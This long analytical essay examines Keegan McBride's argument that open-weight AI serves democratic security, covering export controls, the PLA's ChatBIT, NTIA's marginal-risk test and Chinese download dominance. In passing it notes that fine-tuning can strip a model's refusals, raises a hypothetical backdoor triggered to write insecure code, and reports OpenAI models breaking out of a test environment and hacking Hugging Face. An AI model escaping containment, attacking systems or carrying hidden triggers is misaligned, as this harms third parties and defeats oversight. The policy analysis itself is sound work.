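# Keegan McBride's case for open-weight AI as a democratic national-security asset

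## What McBride argues, and how the argument began

Keegan McBride, a scholar of technology and government, argues that the United States and its allies become more secure when their companies publish AI models for anyone to download. McBride reasons that much of the world will build on free models whatever the US government decides, so the practical choice is between American models and Chinese ones. McBride made this case in June 2024, eleven months after publishing an essay that called for limits on access to advanced AI.

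McBride came to the subject from digital government, the study of how states use data and software. According to *Dr. Keegan McBride*, a profile by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, McBride took master's and doctoral degrees at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia and held a postdoctoral post at the Hertie School in Berlin. McBride then became a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. By August 2025, when McBride joined a Lawfare discussion of open models with Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2025), McBride was mainly a senior policy advisor at the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. By June 2026 McBride was its Director for Science and Technology Policy, according to Interesting Talks' *Tech Geopolitics* (2026), and still held the CNAS fellowship and another at the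 Foundation for American Innovation.

### Open weights and open source

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places models on a spectrum by how much their developers publish. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and lets customers send queries. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, keep it and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with the training code and information about the training data.

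The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must provide the code, the weights and enough detail about the data for others to study and modify the system. They may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it thoroughly. When volunteers checked existing models against the definition, the research models OLMo and Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed.

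McBride mostly writes "open source" for all of these. McBride's November 2024 essay in Just Security, *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, correctly describes Llama as open-weight, but the next sentence names Mistral and Falcon as "other" open source providers. This usage is common, and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) states that "open source" mainly means open weights when applied to AI models.

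The looseness matters because McBride relies heavily on the comparison with ordinary software. People wrote the Linux operating system, and a programmer can read its source code, find a fault and rebuild the system. Nobody can do that with a file of weights. Someone who has the file can test the model as much as they like, which a closed model's customers cannot, but they cannot read the weights to see why it answers as it does or reconstruct how it came to do so. The comparison with Linux therefore holds fairly well for low cost and freedom from a supplier, but badly for outsiders' ability to inspect what they are running.

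### 2023: limits on access

On 8 July 2023, McBride announced on his website his newest article, *Regulation is Not Enough*, published in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The article describes a contest between democracies, which were drafting rules for responsible AI, and authoritarian states, chiefly Russia and China, which were building and exporting their own version of AI. McBride argued that democracies could not win with rules alone and also had to "limit and control access to the world's most advanced AI technologies".

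McBride does not specify exactly which technologies or name the countries to shut out, though the sentences around the phrase leave little doubt that Russia and China are meant. The only concrete control in the essay is the Biden administration's 2022 rules cutting China's access to cutting-edge chips. McBride adds that companies with AI infrastructure can decide which states and firms use it to develop, train or run AI, and cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on "weaponized interdependence", the use of a central position in a network to cut others off. All of this is about chips, cables and data centres. The essay does not mention open models or use the word "weights", although Meta had released the first Llama in early 2023.

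Most of the essay is about what decides the race. McBride names technological leadership, ownership of infrastructure and the support of private companies. Authoritarian states have an edge in technological leadership because they can collect personal and biometric data that a democracy would not. The United States was ahead on infrastructure, but China was challenging that lead through its Digital Silk Road, the technology side of its programme of building infrastructure abroad. McBride's example is the data centres that Chinese telecommunications companies were building where Western providers had little presence.

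Two passages look different in light of what McBride wrote later. In one, McBride took ByteDance's response to the chip rules as a sign of how much private money now counts in geopolitics. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had bought $1 billion worth of hardware. The purchase is also an example of a restriction prompting a company to work around it, which McBride made a central theme a year later. In the other passage, McBride predicted that countries too poor to build their own AI would become "the new battlegrounds", with foreign companies fighting over their markets. In 2023 McBride did not suggest how democracies should win there.

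### 2024: the case for openness

The suggestion came in *Open Source AI* in Just Security, which CNAS, in its summary of *Open Source AI* (2024), dates to 6 June 2024. (Just Security's author page, *Keegan McBride*, carries both essays.)

McBride begins by noting that much of the software that runs the digital world is open source, including Linux and the programming language Python. He argues that AI will also come to depend on widely available open models, so whoever "builds, maintains, or controls" that open ecosystem will strongly influence everyone's digital future. Western policymakers, worried about safety, were drafting proposals that would make open release harder. McBride predicted that if they succeeded, Chinese developers would supply the models instead, and the world's AI infrastructure would take on what he calls techno-authoritarian values.

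McBride grants that it sounds paradoxical for a government as attached to censorship as China's to sponsor something so hard to control. McBride offers two explanations, one from history and one from Western policy.

The historical argument begins in the 1990s, when many in the West expected the internet to undermine authoritarian governments. China was technologically far behind, and President Bill Clinton said in 1997 that greater openness would make it harder for its government to "stand in the way". The Chinese government adopted the internet but regulated it more tightly as it spread, and in McBride's account the technology entrenched the regime. China now has the companies and the talent to lead and does not intend to start from behind again. McBride offers the Digital Silk Road as proof that China can export AI successfully, now referring to the AI-equipped "smart city" systems that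 Chinese firms have sold abroad rather than to data centres, as in 2023.

The policy explanation starts with Western measures against China, including resistance to Chinese undersea cables, restrictions on the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, limits on chips, and exclusion from bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. Shut out of Western technology, Chinese firms turned to open-source alternatives that nobody could withhold from them, including operating systems and the open RISC-V chip design. The measures may thus have backfired by pushing China into the part of the technology world where it can gain the most influence. McBride credits the CHIPS Act with the limits on chips, but they came from export controls that the US government imposed in October 2022, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The 2023 essay had this right.

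McBride asks Western governments to create funding incentives for open-source AI, make international agreements to cooperate on it, and revise procurement rules so that public bodies can use more open-source software. McBride doesn't specify a budget or a responsible agency for any of these. McBride also doesn't say when a model would be too dangerous to publish, which is odd given that the essay's argument blames safety concerns for the policies it opposes. It mentions only that these concerns exist and what harm they will do.

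### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the reasoning of June 2024 runs as follows.

1. The world's digital infrastructure rests on open-source software.
2. AI infrastructure will rest on open models in the same way.
3. The country whose developers lead the open ecosystem gains influence over those who build on it.
4. China is able and willing to lead, in part because Western restrictions pushed its firms towards openness.
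5. Limits on Western open releases would not hold China back and would leave it the field.
6. Infrastructure built on Chinese models would carry authoritarian norms, and infrastructure built on Western models democratic ones.

Hence Western governments should support open release.

The claim about software is common knowledge, and two examples are enough to support it. The claim that AI will follow is a forecast by analogy, and it has turned out about half right. Open models are widely used in 2026, but so are closed ones, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a market in which the two compete for the same customers. McBride needs only the weaker claim that a large part of the world builds on open models, which seems safe to assume.

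McBride gives the most evidence for China's ability to lead, and this part of the essay has held up best. The essay came out seven months before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with an open reasoning model, and in July 2026 the Atlantic Council wrote that the strongest open-weight models had come from Chinese labs since 2025. McBride's explanation for China's turn to openness is weaker, because it shows that open releases followed restrictions but not that the restrictions caused them. Meinhardt and colleagues find that government support played a substantial part but was not the only cause. They also report commercial and professional motives, such as pressure from rivals who had already released their models openly and Chinese researchers' wish for standing in the global AI community. China's willingness to release models openly may not last, either. Xi Jinping endorsed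 open source in July 2026, but Webster points out that the same speech called for "security and controllability", and thinks the Chinese government has yet to decide how to balance the two.

The prediction about limits on Western releases is harder to believe, because China took its lead without them. When Just Security published *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* in 2026, restrictions on American open-weight releases were still a proposal. American companies had mostly chosen to sell access to closed models for commercial reasons. This weakens McBride's diagnosis that regulation is the main danger, but somewhat strengthens the recommendations. If the market does not produce leading American open models by itself, avoiding restrictions will not be enough, and the recommendations for public money and procurement seem to matter most.

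McBride offers hardly any support for the other half of that premise, that limits would not hold China back. In the essay, McBride concedes that China has benefited from Western open models, "though to what extent is still debatable". Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese labs at first built directly on Llama and its architecture. This helped the labs in 2023, though it may have stopped mattering once they had state-of-the-art models of their own.

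### Four benefits under one heading

The June essay relies heavily on the term "influence", but McBride does not break it down. It covers at least four benefits: a say over technical standards, a surrounding ecosystem of users and tools, the spread of democratic values, and faster innovation. Each needs different evidence, and a country could have one without the others.

Standards and ecosystems are the most plausible sources of national advantage, though Linux and Python are awkward examples. A Finnish student started Linux and a Dutch programmer started Python, but neither Finland nor the Netherlands gained noticeable power over the world's computers. The large gains went to the companies, many of them American, that built businesses on top of the software. If AI follows this pattern, the advantage will go to those who sell the chips, cloud services and applications around the free model,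 and publishing the weights is only a way into those markets.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, supplies this missing mechanism from the history of the Digital Silk Road. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national telephone network, without demanding that it liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to win some back. Elsewhere the same approach gave Huawei a leading share of the patents declared essential to the 5G standard. Sharma notes that a model differs from a network because a government that has downloaded it can keep it for ever, and the supplier cannot switch it off. Dependence comes from everything around the model and from the need for the next version. Sharma judges this dependence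 shallow for now, since a ministry that can move to an American model within months is not locked in. McBride's third premise is therefore sound as a description of what could happen if engineers, tools and adapted models accumulate around one country's releases, though this had not yet happened in June 2024.

The claim about democratic values is the weakest of the four, and McBride's own account of the internet undercuts it. The internet was an open technology, largely American in origin, yet McBride says it did nothing to make China more democratic, because the Chinese government decided how people in China could use it. By the same logic, a democracy that adopts a Chinese open model should be able to decide how its citizens use it. McBride could reply that a language model, unlike a network protocol, has content of its own, and can come with refusals and slanted answers about Taiwan already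 trained in. This is a fair point and probably the best defence, but the essay does not make it. The closest it comes is the photograph at the top, in which a Chinese chatbot responds to a question about a war over Taiwan with an error message. Adopters can also try to train the slant out of an open-weight model, which they cannot do with a chatbot on a company's server. McBride offered no evidence in 2024 on how often adopters do this or how well it works.

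McBride's claim that open models increase innovation has the best general support. In the November 2024 essay, McBride adds that developers save money by building on one another's work and that poorer countries may have no other way to take part. But everyone who downloads the model gets these benefits, including Chinese firms. A security argument has to show that the United States and its allies gain more from release than their rivals do, and a general increase in innovation is not enough to show that.

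### How far McBride changed position

McBride had taken no position on open models in 2023, so supporting the "export" of open-source AI in 2024 was not a reversal on that subject, even though the 2023 phrase "limit and control access" makes it look like one. The aims also hardly changed. In both essays China is the rival, private companies are the main actors, and the competition is over the large part of the world that will use AI without building it. Open models address the 2023 essay's problem of the "battleground" countries, which cannot afford to train a model but can download one.

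McBride's opinion of denial as a strategy did change. In 2023 McBride treated the chip rules as part of how democracies compete, but in 2024 suggested that such measures may have backfired, without asking for their repeal. Change of emphasis is the better description overall, except that one sentence in the earlier essay conflicts with the later position. It refers to "the world's most advanced AI technologies", which, read plainly, includes the most advanced models, and in June 2024 McBride wanted Western developers to release "cutting-edge" models.

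One could reconcile the two essays by restricting chip exports while releasing model weights openly, though McBride does not propose this in either. A Chinese lab could then download an American model trained on chips the lab was not allowed to buy. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, warned that published weights could help "countries of concern" build stronger AI industries and undercut the aims of the chip controls.

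## The Chinese military's use of Llama, and whether limits on release would help

Five months after McBride made the case for openness, Reuters reported an example of the danger NTIA had described. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) wrote that six Chinese researchers had turned one of Meta's Llama models into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). American politicians called for restrictions on open models, and McBride wrote his November 2024 essay in reply.

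### What the researchers built

ChatBIT answers questions about military subjects. The researchers built it by fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do, and the researchers did not disclose whether anyone had put it into service.

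Accounts differ on which version of Llama they used. Pomfret and Pang name "Llama 2 13B" and date it to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions Llama 2, but describes a model trained on one trillion tokens (fragments of text) and traces it to Meta's February 2023 paper. Those details fit the first Llama, so McBride is probably right to call it Llama 1.

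There is little evidence that ChatBIT was any good. According to Cheung, it beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, on two standard scores of how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. It also correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna described it incorrectly. Reuters added that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, which seems to be an altered version of a figure from Vicuna's developers. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) put Vicuna's quality at 90% of the ordinary ChatGPT's, with GPT-4 as the judge, and called the test "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna cost about $300 to train, and ChatBIT had been trained on military dialogue, so beating Vicuna on military questions was not much of an achievement.

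Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This is a poor comparison because the trillions are used to train a model from scratch, and fine-tuning needs far less data. Meta had already paid for the initial training, and an open-weight model spares a military laboratory that expense.

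ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung describes how researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft manufacturer, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and reported scores 25 to 31 per cent higher in one simulation. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco studied using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in war games. These papers and simulations show that several military institutions found the model useful enough to work on, but they cannot establish Cheung's conclusion that Llama is improving China's defence capabilities.

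Meta's terms prohibited these uses. A company spokeswoman said any PLA use was "unauthorized", but Meta could do little about it once the researchers had the model. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that developers struggle to enforce such terms on a model anyone can modify.

### The ENFORCE Act

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Reuters story by promoting the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill he had introduced that May. It would have let the president require a licence to export "covered" AI systems, and it expressly defined AI systems to include model weights. A system was covered if it performed well enough to pose a serious national security risk at tasks such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control, or if someone could foreseeably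 modify it to do so. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a final definition.

The bill could have stopped open release without banning it. The ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups pointed out in a letter to the committee that putting weights online makes them available abroad, which counts as an export. A developer cannot obtain a licence for every foreigner who might download a file. Existing export rules exempt "published" software, but only if the publisher puts no restrictions on passing it on. The groups feared that many open models would fail this condition because their licences, like Llama's, forbid certain uses.

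McBride claims that the bill "could effectively prohibit" open releases. That is a fair reading of the text as introduced, which contains no exemption for open models. In May, however, McCaul told members that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By November, he was citing an open model as the reason to pass the bill.

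The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Had it passed, it would probably not have prevented ChatBIT, because the Llama file was already in circulation. A small chatbot from early 2023 also would not have fit well within a definition focused on weapons of mass destruction and automated hacking.

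### Why McBride thinks software controls fail

McBride had opposed the bill before the Llama story broke. In September 2024 he and Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, published *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* in Just Security. They argue that chips get past export controls even though they are physical objects. Smugglers carried them into China, and Nvidia redesigned its products to stay within the rules. They say software is harder to stop because people can copy it, hide it and send it anywhere. An inspector without access to the source code or to much of the system may not be able to tell a covered AI system from any other program.

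Earlier proposals were meant to avoid this problem by controlling AI development, for example through licensing. McBride and Mittelsteadt think it is too late for that, since many developers now publish models that perform almost as well as closed ones. Mittelsteadt had also warned, in Axios' *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024), that controls on closed models would hurt OpenAI and help open-source companies such as Meta get ahead.

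The difficulty of controlling software after release is a good argument against trying to track down copies around the world. It is a much weaker argument against a rule about publication, because companies release major models publicly and under their own names, and a government that stops the upload has no copies to trace. If anything, the difficulty is a reason to make the decision before release. The remaining objection is that other developers, including Chinese ones, would publish something similar. Whether they would depends on how far ahead the American model is.

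McBride and Mittelsteadt accept some controls. They would rely on the Commerce Department's existing powers to restrict AI systems built for particular applications and to use "catch-all" rules against any good that could help someone produce nuclear or biological weapons. If an AI system turned out to enable such weapons, they write, these powers "could likely be applied to stop its export".

The published-software exemption seems to put fully open models beyond the export rules, so export-control powers are least certain for the releases McBride wants to encourage. McCaul went further and told the committee that the department had no clear authority over any AI exports. Using these powers would also be too late if officials discovered the danger only after a model's release, because the export would already have happened.

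### The reply to the Llama story

In a November essay in Just Security, McBride makes four points against restricting open models: the Llama model the Chinese military used was "ancient by AI standards", China had its own models that were as good or better, closed models leak too, and restrictions would give much of the world market to China.

The point about Chinese models has held up well. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens of PLA procurement requests for DeepSeek-based tools over about six months of 2025. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders don't prove that the PLA has working weapons built on these models, and some Chinese military researchers complained of unstable or over-aggressive outputs. Still, the PLA plainly does not need Llama today. It is less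 clear whether it would have had such good domestic models without Llama, since many Chinese labs started from Meta's work.

McBride's example of a leak is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. He notes that Qwen sometimes told users it was Anthropic's Claude. This may be a sign of distillation, but a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot text on the web. *Artificial Eyes*, from the security firm Recorded Future, offers broader support. The firm's analysts judged it very likely that Chinese military developers had built intelligence tools on OpenAI's models as well as Meta's.

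Distilling a closed model is still harder than downloading an open one, though. It copies only some of the model's abilities and gives the developer a chance to notice. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, and that keeping the model closed had helped. McBride is right that closing a model does not keep it from China, but it does slow people down and lets the developer cut them off, neither of which Meta could do with ChatBIT.

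McBride's last point, about the market, needs evidence on which models people adopt. It also does not directly address the concern about military use. Restrictions could drive customers away from American companies and still be worthwhile if the withheld model were dangerous enough.

### What the Pentagon might gain

McBride also cites research suggesting that open models would benefit the US Department of Defense through "supplier diversity, sustainment, cybersecurity, and innovation". The list comes from *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a preliminary assessment.

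CSIS bases its argument mostly on how the Pentagon buys other equipment. Training large models is so expensive that a few companies may dominate the market, and open models would give the Pentagon more suppliers. Tools built on open models would also be easier to maintain over the years, because a rival contractor could take over retuning them, whereas a closed developer is unlikely to hand over its weights. The US Army valued this kind of access enough to reject a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper but did not meet its requirements for an open design. To improve security, the Pentagon could run an open model on its own computers and let outsiders look for flaws. It could also adapt the model to specialised military tasks that commercial developers neglect.

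These benefits are plausible, but CSIS doesn't measure them and calls for follow-up studies of the effects on cost and supply-chain security. Most of them come from the Pentagon having the weights, whether or not the public does. A contract that delivered the weights privately would be enough for sustainment and secure operation, if a developer would sign one. A published model also gives the PLA similar benefits. The Chinese researchers in Jamestown's account like DeepSeek because they can adapt it and run it on drones that have lost their connection.

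### NTIA's test of marginal risk

McBride also finds official support in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden ordered in October 2023. NTIA drew on 332 public comments, consultations with experts and existing research. It tried to estimate marginal risk, meaning the harm that open release adds to what people could already do. For each danger, it compared open models with closed ones and with older technology such as search engines. It also considered whether a future release would add any risk beyond that of the open models already available.

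In mid-2024, NTIA found no open or closed model that gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It was unsure how much open weights added to cyberattacks and thought the clearest near-term effect might be on phishing. It also could not tell how much American models would add to rival countries' own military research.

Based on this evidence, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for now. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and keep the option of restrictions. McBride describes these as recommendations that "embrace openness". That matches the tone of the fact sheet NTIA (2024) issued with the report, but the report itself is less enthusiastic, concluding that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether restrictions were justified or to rule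 them out in the future.

McBride's reply about Llama is an argument from marginal risk, though he does not use the term, and it succeeds for the first Llama model. By November 2024 the PLA could choose among many models at least as good, so withdrawing that one would have achieved almost nothing, even if it had been possible.

Llama was harmless because substitutes were available, not because it was old. A newly released model that is better than every other open model has no substitutes, so an adversary who downloads it gains something it could not get elsewhere. Llama's age therefore does not help to defend such a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) draws the same distinction when it recommends the heaviest testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This matters for McBride's case because his June 2024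 essay asked Western developers to release cutting-edge models.

### Misuse at the frontier

The first argument against publishing an open-weight model is that nobody can take it back. The developer of a closed model can change it or switch it off if it proves dangerous, but copies of an open one stay on other people's computers. NTIA notes that Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. Safety training does not solve the problem, because a user can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a new model. The developer also cannot see who is using the model or for what.

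OpenAI tried to measure the danger of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

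This is the right kind of test, and the result favours McBride for that release, but the trend is less reassuring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as well, and the top scores were within five points of the estimate for human experts. A written test leaves out the laboratory, the materials and the skill of working with them, so these scores do not mean that a novice could make a weapon. Still, they make NTIA's finding of no added help, from a year earlier, a poor guide to later models.

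The gpt-oss results are also dated. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, based on research from 2024 and 2025. With a lag that short, a test from August 2025 is weak evidence about the models people could download at the end of 2026. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

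Another problem with using marginal risk as a standard is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A long series of models could together add a great deal of risk even though each one adds too little to fail the test. NTIA anticipated part of this problem when it warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

McBride has answered some of this. He can fairly say that American restrictions do not reduce a danger that Chinese models already pose, and the September essay accepts that the government should act against a system that helps people make weapons. The November essay states the misuse objection clearly, including the removal of safeguards and the loss of monitoring, but turns to the benefits of openness without rebutting it. Neither essay explains who should test a model before publication, or what test result should prevent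 its release.

McBride could fill this gap without giving up much of his case. An American open model has to be about as good as the Chinese ones to compete with them, and at that level it adds little risk because comparable models are already available. Only a release well beyond the best existing open model would need a stricter test. McBride would then have to accept that the American models most likely to win users from China are also the ones the government has most reason to examine before release.

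## DeepSeek and the contest over whose open models the world uses

In June 2024 McBride predicted that Chinese developers would supply the world's open models if Western governments discouraged open release. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. The licence let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that the release led to chip maker Nvidia's one-day loss, the biggest of any company in US stock market history. R1 supported McBride's view that China could lead, although the West had not imposed the restrictions he had warned about.

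### What McBride made of R1

In February 2025 McBride discussed R1 on Just Security's podcast *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek*. The other guests were Lennart Heim, who studied computing power at the research organisation RAND, and Lauren Wagner, an investor and researcher who had worked at Google and Meta.

McBride rejected the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and said that R1 "reaffirms American dominance". In his view, chips had been getting past the export controls for years, which left China with more computing power than Washington intended. According to the Just Security transcript, he expected the new administration to enforce the controls properly. He predicted that Chinese companies would then keep building good models but "struggle to diffuse their solutions" abroad.

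Later in the same conversation he warned that the rest of the world would be running on Chinese AI if the United States wasn't careful. He was worried because academics and many countries "dropped everything they were doing and ran straight to it". This warning is hard to reconcile with his first forecast. A company that sells answers from its own servers needs more chips as it gains customers, and DeepSeek did run short. Heim noted that soon after the release it stopped accepting sign-ups without a Chinese phone number. But when a company publishes its weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. McBride's first forecast overlooks that chip controls can hold back a Chinese chatbot service while doing little to stop other people from running the model.

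Heim agreed with McBride about the stakes but disagreed about where a supplier's power comes from. He did not think models were "sticky", because researchers and companies would switch quickly if Meta released something better than DeepSeek. He worried more about Chinese firms building a country's data centres, electricity supply and 5G network, because the model could then be bundled with the infrastructure.

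Wagner's case for open models hardly depended on China. She had been advising very large American companies on buying AI, and their technical teams often preferred open models because they could test them in their own systems rather than having to trust the seller of a closed model. She thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "at this point in time", and wanted people to keep checking whether this held as models improved.

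### The Diffusion Rule

The podcast also discussed the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced American chips, with several NATO members in the second tier. It also controlled the weights of closed models, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy*.

McBride thought the rule improved on earlier controls in many ways. His main complaint was the message allies took from it, that they were "second-class countries". He said Eastern Europeans in particular were telling him they should look to open-source AI instead, where China had the best models.

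McBride was gloomier in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, an essay he co-wrote for RealClearDefense, which CNAS dates to 19 April 2025 and which R Street, another Washington think tank, also published. In February he had expected China to struggle abroad. Now he and his co-author wrote that demand for Chinese technology was rising and that many countries, none of which they named, were turning from the United States towards Beijing. They blamed "poorly communicated export controls" and new trade disputes. They asked Washington to explain the Diffusion Rule better, support American open models and invest in digital infrastructure in the markets China is courting. They did not ask for the rule's repeal.

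The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Chinese models took the lead in downloads that summer and their lead kept growing, so the rule can't have been the main reason people chose them. The rule may still have damaged allies' trust, which was McBride's main complaint, but download figures would not show that damage.

When McBride appeared on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in August, Rozenshtein and colleagues introduced the subject as a swift American pivot towards open source. The other guest was Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, who tracks which open models people download. Lambert's figures are the most detailed test of McBride's forecast.

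### What the download figures show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It counts each request for a model's files as a download and assigns the model to the country where its developer is headquartered. In March 2025 American models still led, with 177 million cumulative downloads to China's 97 million. The April essay was therefore wrong to describe Chinese models as appealing "without American alternatives", although Chinese models took the lead only a few months later, in late July. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

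Alibaba's Qwen models account for about four-fifths of the Chinese total. DeepSeek drew the attention, but Alibaba supplied most of the files.

Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, which are models that developers make by adapting existing ones. Chinese models were the starting point for 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. They measure use with data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' queries to many models. Among the most popular open models there, the Chinese share of text processed rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026.

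Other counts put China ahead by different margins. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers 15.8 per cent. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study whose country table appears in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, has China at 44.2 per cent and the United States at 27.9. The gap is wider because the study counts only models in their first year, which leaves out older American models that people still download. In its own review, Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share at 41 per cent over the past year, and reports that about half of all downloads go to models from individuals or groups with no clear home country.

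Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, and three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data are of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one download to the count. Some large American models had far more downloads than expected for their size and age, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at roughly 17 to 20 times the expected number, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected. Lambert and Brand find that the available data on use follow the same trend as downloads, which is a good reason to believe that Chinese models lead, but not to trust the exact size of that lead.

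The biggest gap in these figures for McBride's argument is that they track who developed the models, not who uses them. A student in Shanghai who downloads Qwen adds as much to the total as a ministry in Nairobi. The figures also exclude closed models. They show that people who build with open models now mostly start from Chinese ones, but not that the world's infrastructure runs on them.

### How use might become influence

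*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026.

But Meta and Mistral once had the same advantage and lost it. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later. The share of new derivatives based on European models, mostly Mistral's, fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent in February 2026. Llama kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite few recent releases, so some developers stay with what they know. Overall, though, the record supports Heim's view that people leave a model quickly when a better one appears.

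A supplier has more leverage over customers who buy the model as part of a service. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Huawei's cloud business markets DeepSeek in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

- **Model.** DeepSeek gains almost no hold over the bank, which could get the same file elsewhere and keep it.
- **Hosting.** Huawei gains much more. The bank's data and applications now sit on Huawei's servers, and Huawei can raise the price or suspend the service.
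- **Chips.** If those servers use Huawei's own chips, the bank's engineers may tune their software to them and have to redo some of that work if they move.
- **Standards.** If many customers do the same, local engineers will learn Huawei's tools, buyers will write them into tenders, and other suppliers will have to fit in.

This is how adoption could turn into lock-in, and it resembles the history of Huawei's telephone networks. The lock-in is still hypothetical, because Meinhardt and colleagues document the marketing but don't report how many customers accepted the offer or found it hard to leave. The model also matters less here than in McBride's argument, because Huawei could offer Llama on the same terms and gain the same hold over customers. If an American cloud company hosted DeepSeek, its customers would depend on an American firm.

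The opposite case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. As Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This let it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours without sending data to anyone. The episode was good publicity for Z.ai but gave it no control over Hugging Face.

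Some risks remain even when users copy the weights. Heim warned on the podcast that a developer could train a model to write insecure code in response to a secret trigger, and that users would struggle to detect this. Meinhardt and colleagues know of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. Political slant is a better documented problem.

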